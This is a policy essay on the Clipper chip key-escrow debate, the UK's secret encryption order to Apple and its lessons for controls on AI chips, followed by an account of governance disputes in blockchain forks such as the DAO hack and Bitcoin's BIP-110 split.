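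The split gave less protection against misuse by the government as a whole. Both keyholders belonged to the executive branch, as an opinion piece published by the Computing Research Association (CRA) noted. Harris (1994), testifying for the Justice Department, defended the choice of the Treasury division by noting that it was not part of any Treasury law enforcement agency, but it still answered to the same president as NIST. Either keyholder could physically block a release, but under the procedures each "shall release" its part on receiving a proper certificate, so neither had any say in whether the wiretap was justified. The Attorney General chose the keyholders and approved the release rules, and the Attorney General's department audited the results and could certify requests.

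NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counts 298 comments from industry organisations and individuals, nearly all hostile. The comments were not a representative sample, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them. Ten industry organisations and 199 individuals feared for individual rights, and some said that the government could not be an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that these were "policy issues separate from the technical aspects" of the standard, and that the technical benefits were the same whoever held the keys.

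That is correct about the mechanism, but it does not answer the objection. In the same notice, the Commerce Department found that it did not need to consult the public on who the keyholders were or how they would release keys. People could comment on the standard, but the government treated their main political question as outside the standard's scope.

Giving one part of each key to a court or a civil liberties group would have been a real improvement, because the executive could no longer have acted alone. It would not have satisfied anyone who thought that nobody else should hold a copy of their key. In *NSA's Baker to debate key escrow live on AOL, May 26*, an archived message from a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, karl (1994) took roughly that position. Karl accepted that the designers were sincere and had imposed "a pretty strong set of restrictions and limitations" on the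 government, but thought the discussion should have started from people's right to privacy rather than the government's right to wiretap.

### Why the scheme ended

Using the chip was voluntary for both federal agencies and the public, and the administration promised not to propose laws against other kinds of encryption. It hoped that government purchases would make the chip cheap and common. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA had designed the chip as a drop-in replacement for chips that used the existing standard, which should have made it easy for manufacturers to adopt.

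Customers had little reason to choose the chip, since it gave the government access to their communications and they could get strong encryption without it. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, AT&T's telephone device was the only one of its kind ever built around the chip, and the scheme failed because strong encryption spread among the public. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a design flaw that could let people use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. The project had ended by 1996, although NIST did not formally withdraw the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) until 2015.

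No court or legislature decided whether the government should hold the keys. The chip failed because customers didn't buy it, so the question was still open when officials raised it again.

### The case for access under a warrant

*Encryption and Law Enforcement* (Denning, 1994) warned that encryption could interfere with lawful interception as well as with spying. Denning and Smid credit court-authorised wiretaps with preventing and solving serious crimes, including organised crime and terrorism. If everyone's calls became unreadable, police with a court order would hear only noise. On this view, escrow preserved a power that Congress had granted, with conditions, in 1968 rather than giving the state a new one. It also gave the public stronger encryption than the old standard.

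Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, sat on a panel about the chip in January 1995. According to Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, a questioner asked him whether the president could get the keys at will. Baker answered that the escrow rules required anyone who wanted the keys to have lawful authority. The archive also quotes Denning, who said that year that it would be "folly" to let technology end electronic surveillance, and safer to build in the capability and govern it with good procedures and laws.

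This is a serious argument, and much of its appeal is democratic. An elected legislature had decided when the police might listen, and no engineer had a mandate to reverse that decision by selling telephones with unbreakable encryption. But Denning and Baker assumed that the law would stay good and that officials would obey it, and assurances about cryptography cannot support either assumption. In *Dorothy Denning at it again* (1994), a mailing-list thread, Denning faces the objection that officials could misuse a system that gives them copies of everyone's keys. The reply is that the escrow system should provide "an extremely high level of security for the escrowed keys". That would address theft by outsiders, but the objection also concerned the officials who would hold the keys.

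### The cryptographers' case against it

Leading cryptographers objected mainly on security grounds. In 1997 eleven of them, including Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. By then the US government was promoting "key recovery", a looser version of escrow in which private firms might hold the keys. Its requirements included round-the-clock access, usually within two hours, without the user's knowledge. The cryptographers argued that any such system creates a second route to the data, which the user cannot see or control, and that a collection of keys is far more valuable to a thief than any single key. They also doubted that anyone could run the system securely across thousands of products, key-holding firms and police forces. Businesses did want spare keys for their stored files, but hardly ever for telephone calls, since a caller who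 loses the key can call again.

All eleven joined four others in 2015 to write a sequel, after police and intelligence chiefs revived the demand. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Keys under doormats* that the damage would now be greater because much more of the economy depended on secure networks. They pointed out that good modern systems delete each session key after use, so someone who breaks in later cannot read earlier messages. A system that guarantees access has to keep something that can unlock those messages. It is also more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws.

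Schneier's *More on the Going Dark Debate* lists some warning signs the group drew up for judging new proposals. They include relying on a single powerful key or a small set of them, and using valuable keys repeatedly while claiming that this adds no risk. Clipper did fairly well on the first, since each chip had its own key, but anyone with both agencies' stores could open every chip.

Supporters of access can fairly reply that no system is perfectly secure. In a 2019 speech, William Barr, then the US Attorney General, said that cybersecurity deals in "relative risks" rather than absolute guarantees (quoted in Schneier 2019, *Entries Tagged "crypto wars"*). Barr thought the extra risk worth taking. Baker made a related point in a 2015 newspaper column, which a member of a cryptography mailing list reposted under the heading *Ad hoc "exceptional access" discussion at Crypto'15*. The column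 opens with power company executives who say they share the environmental regulator's commitment to ending pollution, but set a condition before it makes them stop burning coal. The comparison suggests that the technology industry should not escape regulation by declaring it impractical.

Once both sides agree that access adds some risk, the disagreement is no longer purely technical. Cryptographers can estimate how much access raises the chance of a break-in, but someone still has to decide how many stolen backups to accept for the sake of solving a kidnapping, and it matters who makes that decision for everyone who uses the system.

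### Sorting the arguments

Some arguments about key escrow concern security, some the rule itself, and some the authority to impose it. The engineer, the hospital and the foreign government raised the same three issues about the licensed AI chip.

| Argument | Who made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys, logs and guards will prevent unauthorised access | Denning and Smid | Security |
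| Stored keys attract thieves, and complicated systems fail | Abelson and colleagues | Security |
| Wiretaps solve serious crimes, so investigators should keep them | Denning | The rule |
| Criminals will use some other kind of encryption | One industry organisation and 20 individuals, in comments to NIST | The rule |
| The extra risk is worth taking | Barr | The rule |
| Only people with lawful authority will get the keys | Baker | Authority |
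| The government cannot be an independent keyholder | Commenters to NIST | Authority |
| People's right to privacy comes before any right to wiretap | Karl | Authority |

Some of these could go in two rows. Baker's assurance, for instance, depends both on the release system working and on the law's right to decide. But sorting them makes it easier to see why the two sides so often talked past each other, since a guarded room doesn't address Karl's objection and a statute doesn't address a cryptographer's worry about thieves.

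### Would a flawless escrow system have ended the dispute?

Suppose engineers had built a perfect escrow system that releases a key if and only if a judge has signed a valid order. The key stops working when the order expires, and nobody can steal, copy or guess one. Cryptographers have begun to design protocols that aim to allow lawful access without the usual loss of security.

Such a system would have changed many minds. The 1997 and 2015 reports rest largely on security risks, so a reader who objected only because of those risks would have had no reason left to object. The system would also have made wiretaps more lawful in practice, because an official without an order could not have listened at all. Someone who accepted the wiretap laws and distrusted only the people applying them should have welcomed it.

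Even a perfect system would not have satisfied people who disputed the laws, because it would have worked for any valid order, including one under a later statute that allowed wiretaps for minor offences or political protest. In 1994 that was a remote worry for most Americans, but the chips and the stored keys would have outlasted the government that introduced them. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals had asked NIST for a guarantee that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption, but a promise not to propose legislation could bind only the administration that made it.

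People also disagree about what a warrant entitles the state to. Supporters of access often argue that if a judge may authorise a search, the search ought to succeed. Just Security's *Encryption Originalism* rejects the idea that the law must guarantee this, and notes that America's founders used encryption. A warrant to search a house lets the police force the door, but it has never obliged people to write their diaries in a language the police can read. Supporters can answer that a house search nearly always finds what is there, whereas strong encryption can defeat every search of a certain kind. Legislatures did not foresee that when they wrote the wiretap laws. Both positions are reasonable, and even a perfect escrow system would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether anyone should be made to use it.

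### The British principles of 2018

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tried to find common ground in a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare. They proposed six principles for exceptional access, which means any designed way for a government to read otherwise encrypted data:

- The state should seek access only where it has a legitimate need and legal authorisation, and where no less intrusive method would do.
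- Investigators' methods have to change along with technology.
- Investigators cannot expect to get everything every time, even when the need is legitimate.
- Access should be targeted, and should not give governments unlimited access to people's data.
- A solution should not fundamentally change the trust between a service and its users.
- Transparency is essential.

These principles contain substantial concessions to the critics, and the third drops the claim that every lawful search must succeed. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls that the essay also opposed secrecy, arguing that the details of any access scheme would probably come out anyway and that criminals would not simply switch services.

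The replies concentrated on an example in Levy and Robinson's essay, which suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a group chat and leave the encryption intact. In 2019, 47 organisations, companies and experts, including Apple, welcomed the principles in an open letter but said that adding this "ghost" participant would break two of them. The company would have to hide the investigator from people who rely on the app to show them who is in the conversation, which would damage trust and transparency. Levy answered that the example was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

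A working group of the Carnegie Endowment and Princeton University reached a more modest conclusion the same year. Schneier's *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands* reports that the group found no single approach to access could suit every technology, and recommended dividing the debate into parts. This was sensible advice about security and rules but, like the British principles, it did not address cases where several governments claim authority over the same data. "Legal authorisation" is a clear enough condition for an official at GCHQ, but for a company with customers all over the world it could mean authorisation under any of nearly 200 legal systems.

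### The secret order to Apple

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud data readable for users anywhere in the world. Apple normally stores the keys to iCloud backups in its own data centres, so it can hand over a readable copy if the law requires. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that users who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to their backups, photos and notes on their own devices, so Apple has no readable copy to hand over.

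The legal basis was the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It allows a minister, with the approval of a senior judge, to issue a "technical capability notice" that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Investigators need a separate warrant to read a particular person's data. A notice can apply to a company abroad and require it to act abroad. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is challenging the power in court, says a notice can compel a company to remove or weaken encryption, and that the company may not reveal that it has received one.

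Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain on 24 February 2025 and kept it everywhere else. It also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 (*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2025). Hogarth and Milford (2025), two of Apple's barristers, report that the tribunal found that revealing the bare details would not do the harm the government had alleged.

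Martin reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and that President Trump likened the demand to something you hear about with China. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, writes that the demand collapsed under this pressure and returned in a narrower form. Privacy International, another of the groups in the litigation, dates press reports of the second notice to 1 October 2025 in its timeline, *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, and says that the notice covered only "British users". The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case that month because circumstances had changed. Apple told Computer Weekly, in *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, that it was "gravely disappointed" that it still could not offer the feature in Britain.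 In August 2026 newspapers reported that Apple had brought a new challenge.

Throughout, the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld that response to a freedom of information request in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). On 19 November, however, the tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice, and found no proof that saying so would damage national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

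The contents of the notice are still secret, and the tribunal agreed that publishing them in full would do damage. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and should hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not allow ministers to regulate what security a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires. In late November, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and existing users were waiting to hear when they would have to turn it off.

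### Whose law?

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety belong to "democratically elected governments and independent judges", not in the boardrooms of technology companies. This argument about authority is a strong reply to Apple. Nobody elected Apple, and its decisions about encryption affect police work in countries where it has only customers. By contrast, Parliament passed the Act, a judge has to approve each notice, and a tribunal is reviewing this one.

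The argument is weaker against other governments. The first notice reportedly covered users everywhere, so it would have reached the backups of Americans who had no vote in Britain and could not have learned of the order. The US government, which is also democratically elected, objected on behalf of its citizens. Both governments could correctly say they were upholding the law, because access is lawful only under a particular legal system, and each had a different one in mind.

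Narrowing the notice to "British users" reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Privacy International points out that the phrase could refer to citizens, to residents or to anyone within the country's borders. Whether the notice covers a British nurse working in Boston or a French tourist in London depends on the definition. A program that enforces the notice would need one of these definitions written into it, and would have to work out from an account's details whom it covers. Neither cryptography nor more secure key storage can determine which definition to use.

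A rule that every company must obey local law everywhere would be consistent, but it would justify access by any government with a statute allowing it. In mainland China, a Chinese company operates iCloud, and Apple tells customers there that their data stays in the country. In 2015, before the British Act existed, Abelson and colleagues asked whether a British developer whose messaging app had Chinese users would have to give the Chinese police access, which countries respected the rule of law enough to take part in a shared scheme, and who would decide.

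The Clipper chip would have run into the same difficulty if it had sold well. Denning and Smid note that most foreign buyers could have imported it after an initial review. A German company using it would have had both parts of its keys held in Washington, under release rules written by the US Attorney General. In those rules, "lawful authorisation" meant authorisation under US law, which American readers in 1994 might have taken for granted.

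States can settle some of these conflicts by treaty. An agreement between Britain and the United States, in force since 2022, lets each country's investigators request data directly from companies in the other, and bars British requests from targeting Americans. Its authority comes from the two governments, which negotiated its terms and can each withdraw. It covers only those two countries, so people elsewhere depend on whatever their own governments arrange.

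Secrecy weakens the democratic argument too. Voters can hold ministers responsible for a power only if they have some idea how ministers are using it. Liberty cites an estimate that about 40 million people in Britain use iCloud, and for almost two years their government would not tell them whether it had ordered a change to iCloud's security. The tribunal's ruling partly repairs this, because a judge's approval of a notice is more convincing when people know the notice exists.

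### What carries over to AI controls

Key escrow exists to let somebody read what other people have written or said, however carefully the keyholders behave. Many of the proposed controls on AI chips have the narrower purpose of checking a fact that the parties have agreed on in advance, such as the total computing used in a training run. Signed meter readings and zero-knowledge proofs can do that without revealing the model. The objection that no government should hold a key to everyone's private conversations does not apply to these methods, because they involve no such key and give nobody access to those conversations.

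This advantage lasts only while the mechanism reports no more than the agreed facts. How the parties agreed on those facts also matters. Two states that negotiate a list of facts to exchange have consented to it in a much stronger sense than a chip buyer who has to accept the manufacturer's list.

The security arguments apply more strongly to operating licences. An agency that can switch off thousands of chips holds a few very valuable keys and uses them repeatedly, which matches the warning signs that Schneier passed on. A thief could use those keys to switch off other people's data centres, though not to read secrets. Splitting the keys between agencies would help, as it did with the Clipper chip, but would leave the same question about who chose the agencies.

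The Apple case adds the danger of a secret order. The US government announced its 1994 escrow plan and published most of the procedures, whereas Britain used a law that forbids Apple to mention the order. A similar law for chip makers could force one to weaken its firmware and keep vouching for it. Remote attestation relies on the manufacturer's word about the code at the bottom of the chain, so every report would still pass the check. Publishing the firmware's source code and letting outside auditors compare it with the chips would make the change harder to hide, as long as the same order could not bind the auditors.

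The ending of the Clipper dispute is the part least likely to recur. Encryption is software, so once people could download a good program for free, the dispute could end without either side winning the argument about authority. Apple's customers in Britain already have less freedom to switch to an alternative, although they can still store their backups elsewhere. A company that objects to the controls on advanced AI chips cannot download a substitute, because chips are hardware.

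## When a blockchain community splits, what does the protocol decide?

Anyone who dislikes a blockchain's rules can copy the software, change it and carry on with whoever else agrees. Such a change of rules is called a fork, and if only some users adopt it, the blockchain can split into two chains with a shared history. Ethereum split this way in 2016 and Bitcoin in August 2026. In both disputes, people on each side cited the protocol to argue that they were right.

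### How both chains can be valid

Thousands of computers called nodes each keep a copy of a blockchain's ledger. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum at the time of its split, participants called miners compete to add batches of transactions, or blocks, by performing huge numbers of calculations. Each node checks new blocks against the rules in its own software. If a block breaks a rule, the node ignores it and every later block built on it. Among the valid chains, the node follows the one that took the most computing work. Suppose half the nodes allow blocks of up to one megabyte and the other half allow two. If a miner produces a 1.5-megabyte block, the stricter nodes reject it and the others accept it. Both groups have applied their rules correctly, and neither group's software has a rule for deciding which software people should run.

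A soft fork tightens the rules, so nodes running the old software still accept blocks made under the new rules. A hard fork allows something the old rules forbade, so old nodes reject the new blocks. If most miners adopt a soft fork, their chain gets ahead and the old nodes follow it automatically. If few do, the stricter nodes end up alone on a slower chain, because they reject the faster one.

### The DAO

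The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund without directors. It ran as a smart contract, a program that every node on a blockchain executes in the same way. In spring 2016 investors paid in about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million and nearly 15% of all ether at the time. They received tokens to vote on projects with, and anyone who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share into a new fund.

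The bug was in this exit. When a member asked to split off, the program went through three steps:

1. It moved the member's share into the new fund.
2. It paid any reward the member was owed.
3. It reduced the member's recorded balance.

The payment in step 2 could trigger a program belonging to the member. On 17 June an attacker used such a program to request another split before the DAO reached step 3. The DAO's records still showed the full balance, so it moved the same share a second time. A member with 100 ether who repeated the request 20 times would have taken out 2,000. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The new fund's rules blocked withdrawals for about a month, which left time to argue about what to do.

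Those who favored leaving the ether with the attacker argued that the code was the agreement. The DAO's website had told investors that the code on the blockchain set the terms and that no explanation in English could add to them. An anonymous open letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that splitting off with extra ether was a feature of the contract and that using it was not theft.

This argument is hard to support from the code alone. The statement that the code overrode everything else was written in English on a website, and nothing in the code established whether investors should treat a bug as one of the terms. If anything the software permits is fair, then it was also fair for Ethereum's users to replace Ethereum's own software with a version that moved the ether back, since no code forbade that. Opponents of a rescue therefore needed a principle from outside the code.

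Opponents of the reversal had a good argument. People use a blockchain because nobody can reverse a payment, and if Ethereum's leaders could persuade the network to undo one transfer, they could do it again in a less clear-cut case. Many people connected with The DAO also had ties to the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supported the software's development, so the rescuers were helping people close to them, while an ordinary user who lost money to a bug could expect no such help.

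Supporters of a rescue replied that this was plainly a theft, that nobody had knowingly agreed to it, and that the thief would otherwise hold a large share of the currency. They could also point to an informal vote, weighted by token holdings, in which about 87% of the vote favoured the fork. But the voters held only about 4.5 million ether, or 5 to 6% of the supply, so those in favour held less than 5%. The developers of the most popular node software used the result to choose its default setting, which operators could override.

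The fork took effect on 20 July 2016. It moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a new contract, where token holders could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens, and left other transactions alone. Most of the network adopted it. A minority kept mining the old chain, where the attacker still had the ether, and named it Ethereum Classic, which survived as a separate currency. Its community objected to using a rule change to reverse a transaction, but later made other rule changes, such as capping the money supply.

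The rescue's supporters had the stronger case, because investors had put money into a fund and had not agreed to lose it to whoever found a bug. The vote added little to that case. Turnout was too low to show what most holders wanted, and a vote weighted by wealth would not show what most users wanted even with full turnout. Anyone who rejected the fork could at least stay on the old chain.

Sixteen months later the same community faced a similar request and turned it down. In November 2017 a user, apparently by accident, deleted shared code that many digital wallets from the company Parity depended on, locking up more than $280 million of ether. A fork could have restored it without taking anything from anyone, so the case for a rescue looks better than in 2016. But much of the money belonged to a project led by one of Ethereum's founders, and many people saw a bailout for insiders. The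 protocol allowed a rescue both times, and the outcomes differed because of people's judgement about who deserved one.

### A limit on data in Bitcoin

Bitcoin's dispute ten years later was about what the blockchain is for. People had found ways to store images and other files in Bitcoin transactions. *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025) proposed restricting this for one year through a soft fork. The proposal, usually called BIP-110 (short for Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 110), had seven rules. They capped most individual pieces of data at 256 bytes, because modern compression can fit a picture into 300 or 400 bytes. Coins that existed before the rules took effect were exempt.

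Ohm's main argument was that a miner who includes a file in a block collects a fee once, but everyone who runs a node has to store and serve the file from then on and receives nothing for it. Critics answered that Bitcoin should be neutral towards any valid transaction that pays its fee. According to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026), one developer also tested the proposal's claims by embedding an image without using three of the methods the proposal restricted. Ohm accepted that no rule could stop people from disguising data, but thought a rule would still make clear that they were abusing the system.

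Miners could show support by setting a marker, "bit 4", in the blocks they produced. The rules would lock in early if 55% of the blocks in a period of about two weeks (1,109 of 2,016) carried the marker. Bitcoin's usual procedure requires 95%. Ohm justified the lower threshold by the urgency of the problem and the one-year limit.

BIP-110 could go ahead without reaching the 55% threshold. From block 961,632, nodes running it would reject any block without the marker. Because they would count only the blocks they accepted, they would measure 100% support however many blocks they had rejected, and the rules would lock in by block 963,648 at the latest. Ohm writes that the "failed" state in the usual procedure "is never reached".

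Very few miners supported the proposal. The Block reported that 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.53%) carried the marker in the last period before the deadline. All 51 came from one mining pool, Ocean, according to The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled*. Luke Dashjr, the developer who championed the proposal, was Ocean's chairman and chief technology officer.

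On 8 August 2026 a large mining pool produced block 961,632 without the marker. Most of the network accepted it, but the BIP-110 nodes rejected it. They followed a different block 961,632 and then a block 961,633, but two days later their chain still had no block 961,634.

The branch could not easily recover, because Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining only once every 2,016 blocks. Until the next adjustment, each block needed as much work as before the split, but almost all the miners were elsewhere. Dashjr later estimated that the branch had about 0.15% of the earlier computing power. At that rate, a block takes about 6,700 minutes instead of the usual ten, and the next adjustment would have been about 25 years away.

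### Closed, or activated and running?

The next day Jon Atack, an editor of the Bitcoin proposals collection, asked the developers' mailing list to mark BIP-110 as closed, citing the chain split and the stalled branch (Atack 2026, *BIP 110*). Greg Tonoski objected within half an hour. He wrote that BIP-110 "has been activated", that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing it, and that he was running one himself and accepting payments. Mark Erhardt, another editor, replied that the branch had grown by two blocks while Bitcoin's main chain had grown by 134, and that the network had clearly rejected the proposal.

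The proposal's text can settle part of this. BIP-110's data limits would become active one full period after locking in, at block 965,664 at the latest. The branch had reached block 961,633, when nodes required only the marker. Tonoski was therefore wrong that the proposal had been activated, even by the proposal's own definition. He was right that nodes were running it and that its specification did not define any outcome as a rejection.

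Whether the proposal had failed was a separate question, because the specification gave no conditions for failure. A developer posting as Sjors made this point in *BIP 110* (jonatack, 2026), the parallel discussion on GitHub, the site that hosts the proposals. Sjors wrote that the deadline depended on a block number that the branch might never reach, and that the rule about markers made rejection impossible "by its own internal logic". Erhardt judged failure by how many miners had joined. Tonoski correctly answered that the specification contained no such test, but people who had never adopted the specification had no reason to judge by it.

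The editors also set aside their own rules when they closed BIP-110 on 10 August. Under those rules, any member of the community could propose closing a BIP that had been deployed but was no longer in use, and it would be closed if nobody raised a valid objection for four weeks. If a finished BIP had never been deployed, closing it was up to the author. The editors waited for neither the four weeks nor the author's decision. Gregory Maxwell, a long-standing Bitcoin developer, encouraged them to skip the formalities. He argued that the BIP collection was a technical manual and "emphatically not the governance of bitcoin", and that editors who behaved like a court would lead the public to believe they had authority over the currency.

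Maxwell's point holds for nodes, since changing a label in a document does not change what any computer accepts. It is less convincing for people, because the collection helps developers and businesses decide which proposals to take seriously, and the editors control its contents.

### The removal of an editor

Dashjr was also one of the six editors. On 9 August Erhardt proposed removing him, accusing him of favouring his own proposal. Erhardt wrote that Dashjr had tried to assign it a number on Twitter before the mailing list had discussed it, and had approved a change to it within minutes. He also complained that Dashjr did almost none of the editors' daily work and that communication between Dashjr and the other editors had broken down. Dashjr (2026), in *Re: Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors*, called these "false accusations" and said that he had followed the process consistently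 for years.

About 26 hours after the proposal, another editor confirmed that Dashjr no longer had access. The Defiant reports that the editors' rules had no procedure for dismissing anyone, and that a colleague removed him by deleting one line from a list. Several well-known developers had supported the removal. Antoine Riard also agreed with the outcome but objected to the speed. He wanted Dashjr to have at least two weeks to answer the charges during a temporary suspension. Jameson Lopp, another supporter, wrote that "this isn't a democracy" and that the other editors had no obligation to keep working with Dashjr.

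The charge of a conflict of interest was reasonable, because an editor who decides how to handle a disputed proposal should not also be its champion. Riard's criticism was also reasonable, because a body that removes a member for bending its procedures has some reason to adopt a procedure for removing members. Cryptography made it possible to keep an accurate record of who had approved which change, but it could not supply a rule the editors had never written.

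Dashjr continued the fork after losing the post. He remained the lead maintainer of Bitcoin Knots, the node software that had included BIP-110, and anyone could still install it.

### A restart under other rules

The supporters' next step was a hard fork. Dashjr's *Draft BIP*, which he had submitted by mid-November, makes block 961,639 the last under the old mining method. From block 961,640, miners must use a different calculation, BLAKE2b, and the first such block came with a newspaper headline dated 30 August. The change also made mining about four million times easier at the start, so a small group could produce blocks at a normal pace. The list of changes reproduced in *Bitcoin BLAKE2B Chain Split Changes* includes a temporary limit of roughly 300 kilobytes per block and restrictions on data that run until September 2027.

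Dashjr's draft gives the opposite account of the August split. It says that the majority's blocks "were invalid Bitcoin blocks", that their miners had attempted a hostile hard fork, and that their chain is an "altcoin", a currency other than Bitcoin. The blocks were invalid under the rules of BIP-110 but valid under the rules that most nodes were running.

The restart makes this argument harder to defend. Before the restart, BIP-110's supporters could say that their blocks satisfied both the old rules and the new ones, while the majority's blocks satisfied only the old ones. A BLAKE2b block satisfies neither set of rules, so every older Bitcoin node would reject it, including those that had enforced BIP-110 in August. If the restarted chain is the real Bitcoin, that must be because of its purpose or its community, and the majority can give reasons of that kind too.

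As of mid-November, the BIP-110 proposal was closed and Bitcoin's main chain was running without it. The restarted chain was a separate system, but its developers still called it Bitcoin and were submitting its rules to the same mailing list.

### Should people be able to change the rules afterwards?

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who came up with the idea of smart contracts in the 1990s, has made the best-known case for minimizing human discretion. In a 2017 essay, *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*, he argues that institutions can grow only as far as their members can trust each other. Strangers usually need courts, accountants and police to make deals safe, but these are expensive and stop at borders. A blockchain replaces some of them with computation, which is wasteful but cheap and works the same way for everyone. Anyone with the power to make exceptions becomes someone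 users have to trust and others will try to bribe or threaten.

This argument is strong for people who face a corrupt court or a predatory government. It also explains why a good exception can do harm, since everyone who relied on there being no exceptions now has to wonder whether there will be another.

In *Against Szabo's Law* (2019), Vlad Zamfir, a researcher who worked on Ethereum, attacked the norm, which he attributes to Szabo, that nobody should change a blockchain's protocol except for technical maintenance. His main argument is that this norm is a law like any other, made and upheld by people, and has to compete with alternatives. A community that refuses to intervene after a theft has still made a decision about the theft. Zamfir argues that the norm leaves blockchains unable to deal with disputes or harmful uses and leads them toward conflict with ordinary legal systems. He wants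 communities to develop open ways of deciding such questions.

BIP-110 also shows that the norm is hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as maintenance. Ohm presented the data limits as a way to keep nodes cheap to run, which sounds technical. Opponents saw them as a judgement about which uses of Bitcoin are worthy. Both descriptions fit the same seven rules, so a person who sincerely followed Szabo's law could have taken either side.

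Zamfir's view also has a weakness. A community that accepts that it may intervene must settle who decides and how to restrain them, and a poor process may be worse than none. In the Parity case, users left a large sum locked up partly because they distrusted the people who would have benefited from a rescue, which suggests that they see this danger.

In the 2021 essay *The Most Important Scarce Resource Is Legitimacy*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin asks why control of a blockchain does not simply go to whoever owns the most coins or computers. His main example is Steem, a blockchain for social media. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, along with a large stock of its coins, and used voting power to take control under the system's rules. But he couldn't stop many users from leaving for a copy called Hive, which omitted his coins.

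Buterin concludes that the deciding factor is legitimacy. He defines it as a pattern in which people accept an outcome because they expect everyone else to accept it. That expectation can come from a fair process, good results, participation, continuity or even brute force. He calls legitimacy scarce because a community cannot buy it but needs it to get anything done, such as paying for shared software.

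This explains well why the name "Bitcoin" stayed with the majority in August. Exchanges and wallets expected each other to keep following the main chain, which was reason enough for each to follow it. But Buterin's definition concerns what people accept, not whether anyone has a right to rule. By that definition, a ruler who keeps control by force can be legitimate if everybody expects everybody else to obey. It helps predict which side will win a fork, but it doesn't help in judging whether the winners treated the losers fairly.

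Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, draws on the theory of commitment. He compares a blockchain to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes were useful because he could not talk his way out of them, but he would have drowned in them if the ship had been heading for rocks. Werbach wants commitments that are strong enough to rely on but that people can override through a suitable procedure when they must. Societies usually get these from institutions such as courts, and he accepts Lehdonvirta's point that it is unclear why a system with trusted rule-makers needs a blockchain. He thinks building the procedure into the software, for example with automatic votes, would not be enough, because nobody can list every emergency in advance.

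Of the four, Werbach's position fits the cases best. Even the strictest commitment on a blockchain lasts only as long as people keep running the software. Anthony Towns, a Bitcoin developer, notes in *Team Slow and Steady* that today's Bitcoin users cannot bind future users to keep the rules. People can therefore always override the code, and a community can choose only whether to prepare a procedure in advance. Ethereum's community improvised one under a deadline in 2016, and Bitcoin's editors improvised another in 26 hours.

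### Does freedom to fork amount to consent?

Supporters of blockchains often say that these disputes matter less than they seem to, because nobody has to accept the result. In their view, anyone who is free to leave a chain but stays after its rules change has agreed to the change. If that were right, a blockchain would have a better claim to its members' consent than any state has to its citizens' consent.

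People have long made this argument about governments. David Hume answered it in 1748 by imagining a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. Staying is evidence of consent only if a person could leave without unbearable hardship.

Forking a blockchain is much easier than emigrating. The software is free, and anyone who held coins before a split holds them on both chains afterwards, so a dissenter can try the new chain without giving up the old one. Ethereum Classic's supporters used this freedom to dissent and ended up with a working currency.

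A dissenter cannot copy other people. Money is useful because others accept it, so a perfect copy of a currency with one user is worth nothing. *The good and the bad about Bitcoin-BLAKE2b* (Tauri, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous supporter of the restarted chain, says that moving to it would mean losing, among other things, much of the network effect, perhaps 80 to 99% of the price at first, and the use of existing wallets until their makers add support. These are guesses, but Tauri wanted people to move and so had little reason to exaggerate the losses.

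Some assets keep their value on only one chain after a split. A dollar-backed token is a claim on the company that issued it, and the company will pay that claim only once. Before Ethereum changed its way of producing blocks in 2022, the issuers of the two largest such tokens announced that they would support only the new chain. Copies of those tokens on the old chain would have been worthless. The two private companies therefore had a large influence on which chain was worth using, although no protocol rule gave them that role.

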